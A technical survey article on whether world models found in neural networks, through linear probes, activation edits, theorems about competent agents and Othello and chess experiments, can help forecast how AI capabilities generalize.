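# World-model quality as evidence for forecasting how AI capabilities generalize

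## World models, probes and what counts as a forecast

A world model is a representation of the state and rules of the domain behind a neural network's data, which the network holds internally and uses to produce its outputs. Researchers have looked for world models mainly in networks that learn by predicting sequences. For instance, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello comes to represent the positions of the discs internally. World models matter for forecasting because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A network with an accurate world model might cope with situations that were absent from its training data, and it might also be close to an ability that no test yet shows. Both inferences can fail at several points.

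### Sequence prediction, activations and checkpoints

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of such predictions, as Zhu (2026) sets out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*:

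p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training penalizes the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one quarter gives a penalty of ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. The average penalty over unseen text is the pretraining loss, which is the most familiar measure of a model's progress and the easiest to obtain. No part of the procedure refers to boards, streets or birth years, and the tokens can also be chess moves or the turns of a taxi.

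The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update a list of numbers for every token. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, that list is 4,096 numbers long. Activations vary with the input, whereas the weights, which determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's, change only during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can run the same input through a series of checkpoints to see when some property of the activations appeared.

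### World models and surface rules

Zhu lists other uses of the term: learned simulators, video generators and models of how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Engineers build those systems to predict an environment. A network trained only to continue sequences is a harder case, because nobody specified an internal model and researchers have to look for one.

Good predictions do not show that a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that crediting the program with a model of the game would be unhelpful. A real network is more likely to hold a patchwork of surface rules, such as "after these two moves, that reply is common". The difference between a world model and a table or patchwork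 matters when the input is unfamiliar. Two orders of play can lead to the same board. A network that computes the board can treat both orders alike, even if one of them never occurred in training, while a table or patchwork has an answer only where an entry or rule fits. Coherence is the degree to which a model treats situations that are the same in the world as the same, and different ones as different.

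Li and colleagues give a definition that experimenters can test. Let W be the world, and α the process of observation that turns the world into data. The early part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations Z, and the remaining part, f₂, turns Z into the output. The activations contain a world model M if two simple functions agree, one (φ) leading from the world to M and the other (g) leading from the activations to M:

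g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the living room, α is the camera, and M is a floor plan with the robot's position on it. The function φ gives the robot's true position on the plan, and g reads a position from the activations. If the two positions match wherever the robot stands, the network contains the floor plan in the required sense. Both functions have to be simple, because a complex enough g could compute the position itself from camera data that the network had only passed along. Simple usually means linear for g, but for φ it often means only that a person can describe the function. The equation only needs to hold approximately, since few networks do anything perfectly.

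That much still admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further terms.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M straight from the input |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads M straight from the output |
| Causal | M predicts some varying aspect of the output, including after an edit to the activations |
| Causally complete | M determines the whole output |
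| Local | The model holds only for some states of the world |

Finding geography in a language model's activations is not enough to meet the "learned" condition. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear layout of geography and social relations, so the network may not have worked it out itself. "Emergent" means that the task does not require the representation, not that it appears suddenly. A sentiment classifier whose activations contain sentiment does not qualify, for example, because its task forces that result. Causal completeness is realistic for small synthetic tasks, but Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

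They also deliberately keep their definition minimal. It covers the state of the world but not the consequences of actions, and a network can meet it while still relying on brittle heuristics for part of its output. Forecasting needs more, because behavior in a new situation depends on the rules as well as the state. Zhu cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the effects of an unfamiliar intervention.

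### Linear probes

In practice researchers look for the function g by fitting a linear probe:

ŷ = w · a + b

The vector a holds the activations at one place in the network, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and ŷ is the probe's estimate of the property. For categories such as noun and verb, the probe computes one score per category and converts the scores to probabilities. The researcher collects inputs with known answers, chooses the w and b that give the smallest error on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest.

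In a toy network with only three activations per token, a probe for a named person's birth year might have w = (10, −4, 0) and b = 1940. A name that produces the activations (3, 1, 5) gives 30 − 4 + 0 + 1940 = 1966. A name that produces (−1, 2, 5) gives −10 − 8 + 0 + 1940 = 1922. If the two people were born in 1965 and 1924, the probe is off by one year for the first and two years for the second. If it does about as well on people who weren't used to fit it, birth year is decodable from these activations.

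A low probe score does not prove that a network fails to encode a property, because the network may encode it in a form that a linear function cannot read. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), advises against drawing that conclusion from low accuracy.

### How a good score can mislead

A probe may score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed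 only by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a larger nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

The safeguard is limited because selectivity measures a probe's capacity to memorize, and a probe could still compute the property in some other way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word a single fixed label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore to memorize the labels.

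A linear probe can also score well just because the network is wide. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden coordinates through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about a hundred units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. Trained and untrained networks differed in how much of the activations' variation the coordinates explained, which was about 99% for a network trained with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 20% for the random one. The paper studies vision models, and its standard is demanding because the chosen property must dominate the activations. The less demanding lesson, that a probe on a trained network should be compared with a probe on an untrained one, applies generally.

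Then there are correlated features. Word frequency, for example, goes along with part of speech, and a probe may pick up the one while the researcher believes it reads the other. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out how ordinary fitting makes this worse. Take one of the principal directions in which the activations vary. The probe's weight along it is

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

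where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary least squares sets to zero. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 with the property and a variance of 1, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without the penalty their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that barely moves and has almost nothing to do with the property. With λ/n at 0.1 the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

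Emneby and colleagues found this pattern when they read birth years from Llama-2-7B. The unpenalized probe had a mean squared error of 0.067, against 0.25 for a penalized one. They scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts used to fit them, so some of that advantage is surely overfitting. They then tested whether the model used either probe's direction, and the penalized probe did better.

### Interventions as a test of use

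A property is causally used if changing its representation changes the output in the way the property predicts. Emneby and colleagues took two people born in different decades, moved the activation along the probe's direction from one to the other, and checked whether the model's predicted decade followed. The error was 13.7 for the unpenalized probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 for the penalized probe, close to the 6.4 of a direction they had optimized for the edit. The unpenalized probe was the better decoder, but it had found a direction that the model does not use. They found the same result in a toy transformer for which they could enumerate every input, so a shortage of examples is not the whole explanation.

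Another method is to erase the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing*. In the simplest case the experimenter removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights:

ã = a − (a · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the three-number example, this turns (3, 1, 5) into roughly (0.76, 1.90, 5), and the probe now returns 1940 for everybody. If the network's answers about birth years get worse, the erased information mattered. Elazar and colleagues tried the method on Google's language model BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much the model's task depends on that property.

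In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, another Google model, as it labels factual statements true or false. They split the activations into thousands of components and compared those the probe weights heavily with those that most affect the model's answer. The two sets shared about 12% of their components. Removing shared components flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for components that only the probe weights heavily and 1% for random ones.

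Intervention results can also be misread. Barez and colleagues note that erasing information may change nothing because the network keeps a second copy, and that an erasure that does damage may have removed more than its target. An edit can also produce the expected output through a pathway the network does not normally use. A swap that moves the answer to the predicted value is therefore better evidence than an erasure that only lowers a score.

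### Four steps from a world model to a forecast

Anyone who argues from a world model to a future ability has to establish four things.

1. The property is decodable: a probe reads it from the activations, and does clearly better than on control tasks and untrained networks.
2. The network causally uses it.
3. That use supports success out-of-distribution, meaning on inputs unlike the training data in some stated respect.
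4. A researcher can measure all this before the success appears in the model's behavior.

The inference fails if any step fails. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance.

The birth-year example shows that decoding a representation doesn't establish that the network uses it. Even a network that uses a representation on familiar inputs may fail to compute it correctly on unfamiliar ones. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) describes a network that has a faithful street map and causally uses it, but still makes illegal turns on unfamiliar routes. As a partial check, Kutluozen and colleagues suggest fitting a probe under one condition and testing it under another. This shows whether the representation carries over, but not whether the behavior does.

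Timing is a separate difficulty. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers usually derive their internal measures of progress from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This can show that a sign was there, but a forecaster would have needed to know in advance what to look for. Representations also drift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint is less accurate at another. Refitting the probe each time solves that problem but gives it more chances to learn the task itself rather than detect what the model represents.

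A network may succeed on new inputs even if researchers find no world model in it. It may have a world model in a form the probe cannot detect, or it may succeed without one.

### What makes an indicator a forecast

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes reliably before an ability appears in behavior. Many published signals rise at about the time the ability appears, which is a much weaker property. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) proposes scoring such signals the way weather forecasts are scored. Howe tests the idea on small transformers that learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The early sign is an attention head (a component that copies information between positions) that attends to the previous token.

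The forecaster must define the event before seeing the result, preferably as an absolute level of performance. Howe at first counted an ability as present once a run reached half of its eventual maximum. A single outlier late in one run made this rule fail, and the rule could not have been used during training because the maximum is not yet known.

Lead time is the amount of training between an alarm and the event it is meant to predict. An alarm with no lead time detects the event but does not forecast it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports on a monitor meant to catch models as they turn broadly harmful during further training. In the 24 runs with both an alarm and an event, the alarm came before the event in 4, at the same time in 16 and after it in 4, with an average lead of 0.4 training steps. *Detection Is Not Early Warning*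 (2026) reports a similar problem on a shorter timescale, with probes that should fire before a model's response falls into a loop. On text from unfamiliar sources, probes on Llama and Mistral models still caught nearly every failure, but they fired beforehand in only 20% and 12% of cases, respectively.

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the indicator still fires. The lower it is, the more an alarm can be trusted. If an indicator fires in nine out of ten runs that gain the ability and one out of ten that do not, and only a tenth of all runs gain it, half of the alarms are false. Measuring the rate requires runs that cannot gain the ability, because a run that stopped too soon might have gained it later. Howe made such runs by removing all repetition from the data, or by using a one-layer network that cannot perform induction. The early sign gave no false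 alarms in ten of these runs on a simple artificial language, but it gave ten out of ten on a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself.

To fix this, Howe required the early sign and a slight improvement in behavior to occur together, and this combined alarm never went off in the 33 blocked runs. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise no alarms in 33 runs almost one time in five.

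Finally, an internal indicator has to improve on simpler measures. Across 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the internal indicator ranked the runs by when induction would appear with a correlation of 0.977. A plain threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, achieved the same correlation but gave less warning. The loss crossed its threshold a median of 50 steps before induction appeared, and in some runs after it, while the internal indicator gave 975 steps of notice, about 15% of the training up to that point.

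## Theorems that a broadly competent agent must contain a world model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind limit how broadly competent an agent can be without a world model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps deciding well while its environment changes in many ways must have learned how the parts of that environment affect one another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach many multi-step goals must have learned what its actions lead to. Some researchers have denied that competent agents need a world model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior can arise without internal representations, because the world is its own best model.

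An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that determines its choice in each situation. "Learned" means that an observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices alone.

### Regret

Both theorems measure competence by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy. The 2024 theorem uses a difference in expected utility:

δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

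If the best policy earns 0.83 on average and the agent earns 0.75, the agent's regret is 0.08. The 2025 theorem uses a relative version of regret called the failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, so if the best agent reaches a goal 60% of the time, this agent reaches it at least 54% of the time.

### The umbrella and the barometer

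An agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It rains on 30% of days, and the barometer reads low on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The agent earns 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so it should carry the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. A low reading means a 66% chance of rain and a high reading 5%. The best policy is therefore to carry the umbrella only when the barometer reads low, which earns an average of 0.83 per day.

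Then someone sets the needle to low by hand and tells the agent. The reading now carries no information, the chance of rain is 30% again, and the agent should leave the umbrella at home, which earns 0.7. An agent that still follows the needle earns 0.3, a regret of 0.4.

The agent could not have learned from records of past readings and weather that the needle doesn't control the weather. Those records fit equally well with a world in which it does, where setting the needle to low would bring rain 66% of the time. An agent that does well after someone sets the needle must therefore also know something about what causes what.

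An observer can recover the numbers as well, by a method that follows Richens and Everitt's proof:

1. Tell the agent that, with probability q, someone has set the needle to low and left the weather alone. Otherwise, someone has set the needle to low and made it rain.
2. Raise q from 0 to 1. The agent carries the umbrella at first and leaves it at home by the end. Note the q at which it switches.
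3. At that point both choices are equally good, so the overall chance of rain is one half. If p is the chance of rain when only the needle has been set, then qp + (1 − q) = 1/2, and p = 1 − 1/(2q). A switch at q = 0.714 gives p = 0.3.
4. Repeat with the needle set to high. The answer is again 0.3, so the needle does not affect the rain.
5. To find how rain affects the needle, tell the agent that with probability q someone has made it rain and left the barometer alone, and that otherwise someone has kept the day dry and set the needle to low. The agent sees a low reading. It should carry the umbrella if 0.9q is greater than 1 − q, so it switches at q = 0.526, and (1 − q)/q returns the 0.9.

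An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate of p. With a regret of up to 0.05, the switch in step 3 could fall anywhere from 0.68 to 0.75, which puts the estimate between 0.26 and 0.33.

### The theorem about changing environments

A causal model consists of a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Richens and Everitt suppose that the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift in a large set. The observer can then construct a causal model whose probabilities satisfy

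|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. The model covers every variable that affects the utility, including those that affect it only through what the agent observes. When δ > 0, the reconstructed diagram may lack some weak links, but it contains no false ones.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

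- The shifts include every way of fixing or altering single variables without reference to the others, and all random mixtures of these. The agent has to cope with them even for variables it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Unannounced shifts are harder, so the knowledge that the theorem demands is necessary for them too.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that its utility depends on. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, has no effect on the weather.
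- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The environment contains no exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but never its average. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments in this sense.

The first assumption is by far the most demanding, and no real system is likely to meet it. Richens and Everitt expect that one could still learn part of the causal model from an agent that copes with fewer shifts, but they do not prove this. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan relaxed the third assumption in 2025 by extending the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

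### The theorem about goals

In the 2025 theorem, the environment is fixed and the goal varies. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent can reach any state from any other. These transition probabilities are the world model to be recovered. They describe the environment's rules, whereas a probe for a board position recovers only the state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

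If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on all goals up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof turns the agent's first move into a bet. Suppose that a robot presses the button of an unreliable lift, which comes 30% of the time. The observer, who doesn't know this number, proceeds as follows:

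1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It may turn left first, and then succeeds if the lift comes at most k times in ten attempts. Or it may turn right first, and then succeeds if the lift comes more than k times.
2. Record only the first move, which commits the robot to one side of the bet.
3. Repeat for each k from 0 upward. The chance of at most k arrivals is 15% for k = 1, 38% for k = 2 and 65% for k = 3. The best policy therefore turns right up to k = 2 and left from k = 3.
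4. Divide the k at the switch by the number of attempts, which gives 3/10 = 0.3.
5. Do the same for every other state, action and outcome.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4. More attempts narrow the range. A hundred attempts make a goal of depth 201, and with a failure rate of 0.1 the bound is about 0.05. For the same bound to hold, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has to handle goals nine times as deep. Even an agent that mostly fails must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

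Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for the better of those two agents at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the bound. This matters for forecasting because unfamiliar situations often depend on transitions that were rare in training.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. But the agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure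 can recover a model known to be there, but it provides little evidence about networks that weren't built to plan with one.

### Extensions to random choices and hidden states

The original proof requires an agent that never randomizes, observes its environment fully, and performs tolerably well on every either-or goal the observer sets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the first two conditions are unnecessary when the agent's failure rate is below one half. Above that rate the method fails, because an agent that chooses between the alternatives by coin toss already does half as well as the best agent. The paper also shows that, for agents that do not randomize, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster with goal depth.

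The result for hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes points out, because it holds even if all states look alike to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete its attempts, so it only has to get the opening bet right. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result.

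*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on each of the observer's goals with a limit on average regret, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. If average regret over all bets is 2%, wrong choices on bets where one side has at least a 75% chance of winning make up at most 3% of all bets. The agent's memory must also distinguish any two histories that call for opposite confident bets, or the agent will lose some of those bets.

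Nayebi's conclusions apply only to the distinctions that the tasks test. When states are hidden, even perfect bets may not reveal the agent's probabilities, since an agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 bets the same way as one that gives it 0.9. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with various odds reveals these probabilities. Without such choices, good performance shows only that the agent knows which outcome is more likely.

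### Why a forecaster needs the converse

Both theorems imply that a broadly competent agent contains a world model, but a forecaster who finds a world model wants to infer that the agent is competent. Suppose a developer examines 100 checkpoints, ten of which are broadly competent. All ten contain an accurate world model, as the theorems require. If 40 others also contain one but use it poorly, only ten of the 50 checkpoints with an accurate model are broadly competent.

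Richens and Everitt do prove a converse. Given a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε, it is possible to work out policies whose regret is proportional to ε, for any utility that depends on the modeled variables. In the umbrella example, an error of 0.05 in the chance of rain costs at most 0.1 in expected utility. But "possible to work out" conceals several requirements:

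- **The right variables.** The model must include the common causes of the things it describes, and everything that the utility depends on. A perfect model of rain and readings is no help if it has no place for a hand on the needle.
- **Knowledge of the shift.** The agent has to know what has changed or infer it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner for unannounced shifts, which has to keep track of probabilities for both the current state and the change that may have occurred.
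- **Adequate planning.** Something has to compute the best decision from the model, and small errors compound over long plans. The theorem shows that a good policy exists, not that a given network will find it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which borrows Richens and Everitt's notion of a robust agent, simply assumes that agents make the best use of their world models.

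The theorems can be used more directly to rule abilities out, at least in principle, because an agent without an accurate world model cannot be competent at goals that take many steps or across many distribution shifts. But a forecaster would have to show that the agent lacks such a model, and a probe's failure to find one does not show that.

The extraction procedure needs no access to activations, but it doesn't get around the problem, because it recovers the model from behavior and so works only once the agent is already betting well. It can give warning only if an agent handles the simple bets but not yet the harder tasks in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that abilities may emerge this way because training on many simple tasks forces the agent to learn a model, which could then support tasks it never practiced. The first half of that account follows from their theorem,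 but the second depends on planning.

### Short horizons and models that no probe finds

The theorem about goals gives no useful bound at depth 1. Richens and colleagues show that no proof could give one, because an agent can be perfect at one-step tasks without a world model. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is best, not how likely the outcome is. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about those probabilities.

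Pretraining on text is different again, because the loss rewards accurate probabilities instead of a best choice. But these are probabilities of tokens, and neither theorem shows that a system that predicts them accurately must contain a model of the world the text describes.

The theorem shows that the policy of an agent with long horizons contains a world model. The network computes the policy from its activations, so the information has to pass through them, but it need not take a form that a linear probe can read. The observer assembles the model from answers to many separate goals, and no single run of the network has to contain a transition probability. A table listing the right first move for every bet would satisfy the theorem, although Li and colleagues' definition of a world model is meant to exclude such lookup tables. The theorem therefore does not show whether the network uses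 the model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

An agent may also know its environment but plan too badly to meet the theorem's conditions. The extraction procedure may then miss knowledge that a probe would find. If the agent still acts consistently with its own beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

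## Othello and chess networks that track the board

Board games allow a direct test of whether a network trained only on move sequences has a world model. The rules determine the board after every move, so researchers can compare the true board with the one a probe reads from the network's activations. They can also count how often the network predicts an illegal move, in ordinary games and in unusual ones.

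### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves shows where every disc went but not its current color, since a disc can change color many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. Nothing in its input indicates that the tokens are squares, that some squares are neighbors, or that discs change color. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second version was trained on about 140,000 championship games.

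The main version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version had far fewer games to learn from, and the players in those games were trying to win, so they rarely made legal but poor moves.

A network could score this well by memorizing games. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data and retrained the network. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, although a quarter of the tree of possible games was missing from its training. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may still have appeared in training. The result shows that the network can handle unfamiliar sequences, which a lookup table could not do, but it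 is weaker evidence about unfamiliar boards.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues first fitted linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a probe on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the trained network and about 25% for the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

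Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing the probe's labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and a linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves, but a linear probe applies the same weights on every move, so it cannot swap the labels each turn to recover black and white. A forecaster who had probed only for black and white would have concluded that the network did not represent most of the board.

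Much of a probe's score may also come from information that can be read directly from the move list. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this with a baseline that records which player placed each disc but never changes a disc's color. The baseline was right on 80% of squares and the linear black-and-white probe on 74% in Garg's comparison, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network represents more than the move list. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, which Garg puts at 92% of the possible improvement. This probe therefore does detect the color changes, which the network has to compute.

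The finding holds for several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama-2. They report that all seven learned the board layout, and that matching the models' features to the board without labeled examples reached up to 99% accuracy. The models' board features were also very similar to one another. Training on game records therefore probably produces a representation of the board generally, but these results do not test how the models play from unusual positions.

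### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by changing one disc at a time in that representation. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output changed to the new color, and repeated the edit in each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original color. If the network uses the representation, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the edited board.

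The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board. They counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong prediction counted as two errors. Over 1,000 edits that produced boards a real game could reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong prediction for every 17 boards. Its unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards.

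Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The average there was even lower, at 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is some of the best evidence that a network can apply a world model outside its training distribution, because no training game could have contained these boards. But each board differed by only one disc from a board the network had just computed from a legal game, and the experimenters put that change directly into the activations. The test therefore shows that the network can find legal moves on a board slightly different from a reachable one, but not that it can work out the board correctly after a strange series of moves.

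Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Their edits left an average of 0.10 errors when changing a disc's color and 0.02 when erasing one.

A network can use the same board representation for more than one set of rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear. Editing the network's board representation in one game worked almost as well with probes fitted on the other game as with that game's own probes. A separate mechanism in the middle layers determined which game's rules the network applied. So even when a probe reads the board accurately, the network could continue from that board in more than one way.

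### Many local rules

Othello-GPT cannot update its board move by move, because that would take as many layers as there are moves in the game, as Nanda and colleagues point out. A game can last up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it must use shortcuts that work in parallel.

In 2024 a group of researchers argued in a forum post that these shortcuts are many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward the opponent's color. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 holds a disc of the wrong color, but later layers usually correct the result. Other units respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure,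 but they thought it unlikely.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this account on a larger scale. They fitted a short decision tree to predict the activation of each neuron (a single unit within a layer) from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares away from the center, this cut the probability the network gave the square by more than 90% in 34% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. So the network does use the rules, but in most positions it still largely worked without the neurons that were switched off.

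Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the fully correct board, so the network does not always rely on the whole board to predict them. When few empty squares are left, a simpler test may be enough, such as whether a square is empty and surrounded. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to combine such tests with the board representation.

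*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises through the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate counts only the network's most probable move, so sampling moves from the network would produce many more illegal ones late in the game. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the shortcuts cause this rise.

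The local-rules account is compatible with the world-model account. The probes and edits show that the network computes a board and uses it, and the local rules describe how it does so. Even an exact procedure would look like many small checks if a network ran it in parallel. Whether the rules are exact matters for unusual positions, because a rule that is only usually right can fail when its conditions occur in a rare combination. Such failures would barely change an average over random games.

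### A search for chess games that cause illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its most probable move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and they searched directly for counterexamples. A single one shows that a network is unsound, and the share of games in which an attacker can force one shows how fragile the network is.

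Their attacker plays White and the network plays Black. The strongest attack works as follows:

1. List all of White's legal moves.
2. For each one, run the network on the game so far plus that move, and note the probability of its likeliest illegal reply.
3. Play the move for which this probability is highest. If it would be 2% after one move and 15% after another, play the second.
4. Let the network answer with its most probable move. Stop if that move is illegal, and otherwise start again.

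White never breaks the rules, so every position is one that could occur in a real game.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, each with 86 million weights, on six collections of games. Three contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each collection they used two training objectives, ordinary next-token prediction and one that taught the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations. They also trained a version of each network jointly with a linear board probe, hoping to improve its representation of the board.

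None of the 24 networks was sound. Starting from openings in the training data, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. Networks trained on larger collections of games were harder to defeat. The attack was least successful against the two networks that learned the Lichess games by next-token prediction. It succeeded in about 35% of games against the one trained jointly with a probe, and in just under 39% against the one trained without. On ordinary test games, the network trained without a probe made legal moves 99.85% of the time. At that rate, about 9% of games with 60 replies would contain an illegal move even without an attacker.

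The Lichess network trained without a probe was harder to attack partly because its games began with known openings. When Balogh and Jelasity began with random legal moves instead, the attack's success rate rose to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 50% of games after 60 random opening moves, up from 11% with known openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good play predicts good moves, which keep the game close to its training data and hide gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

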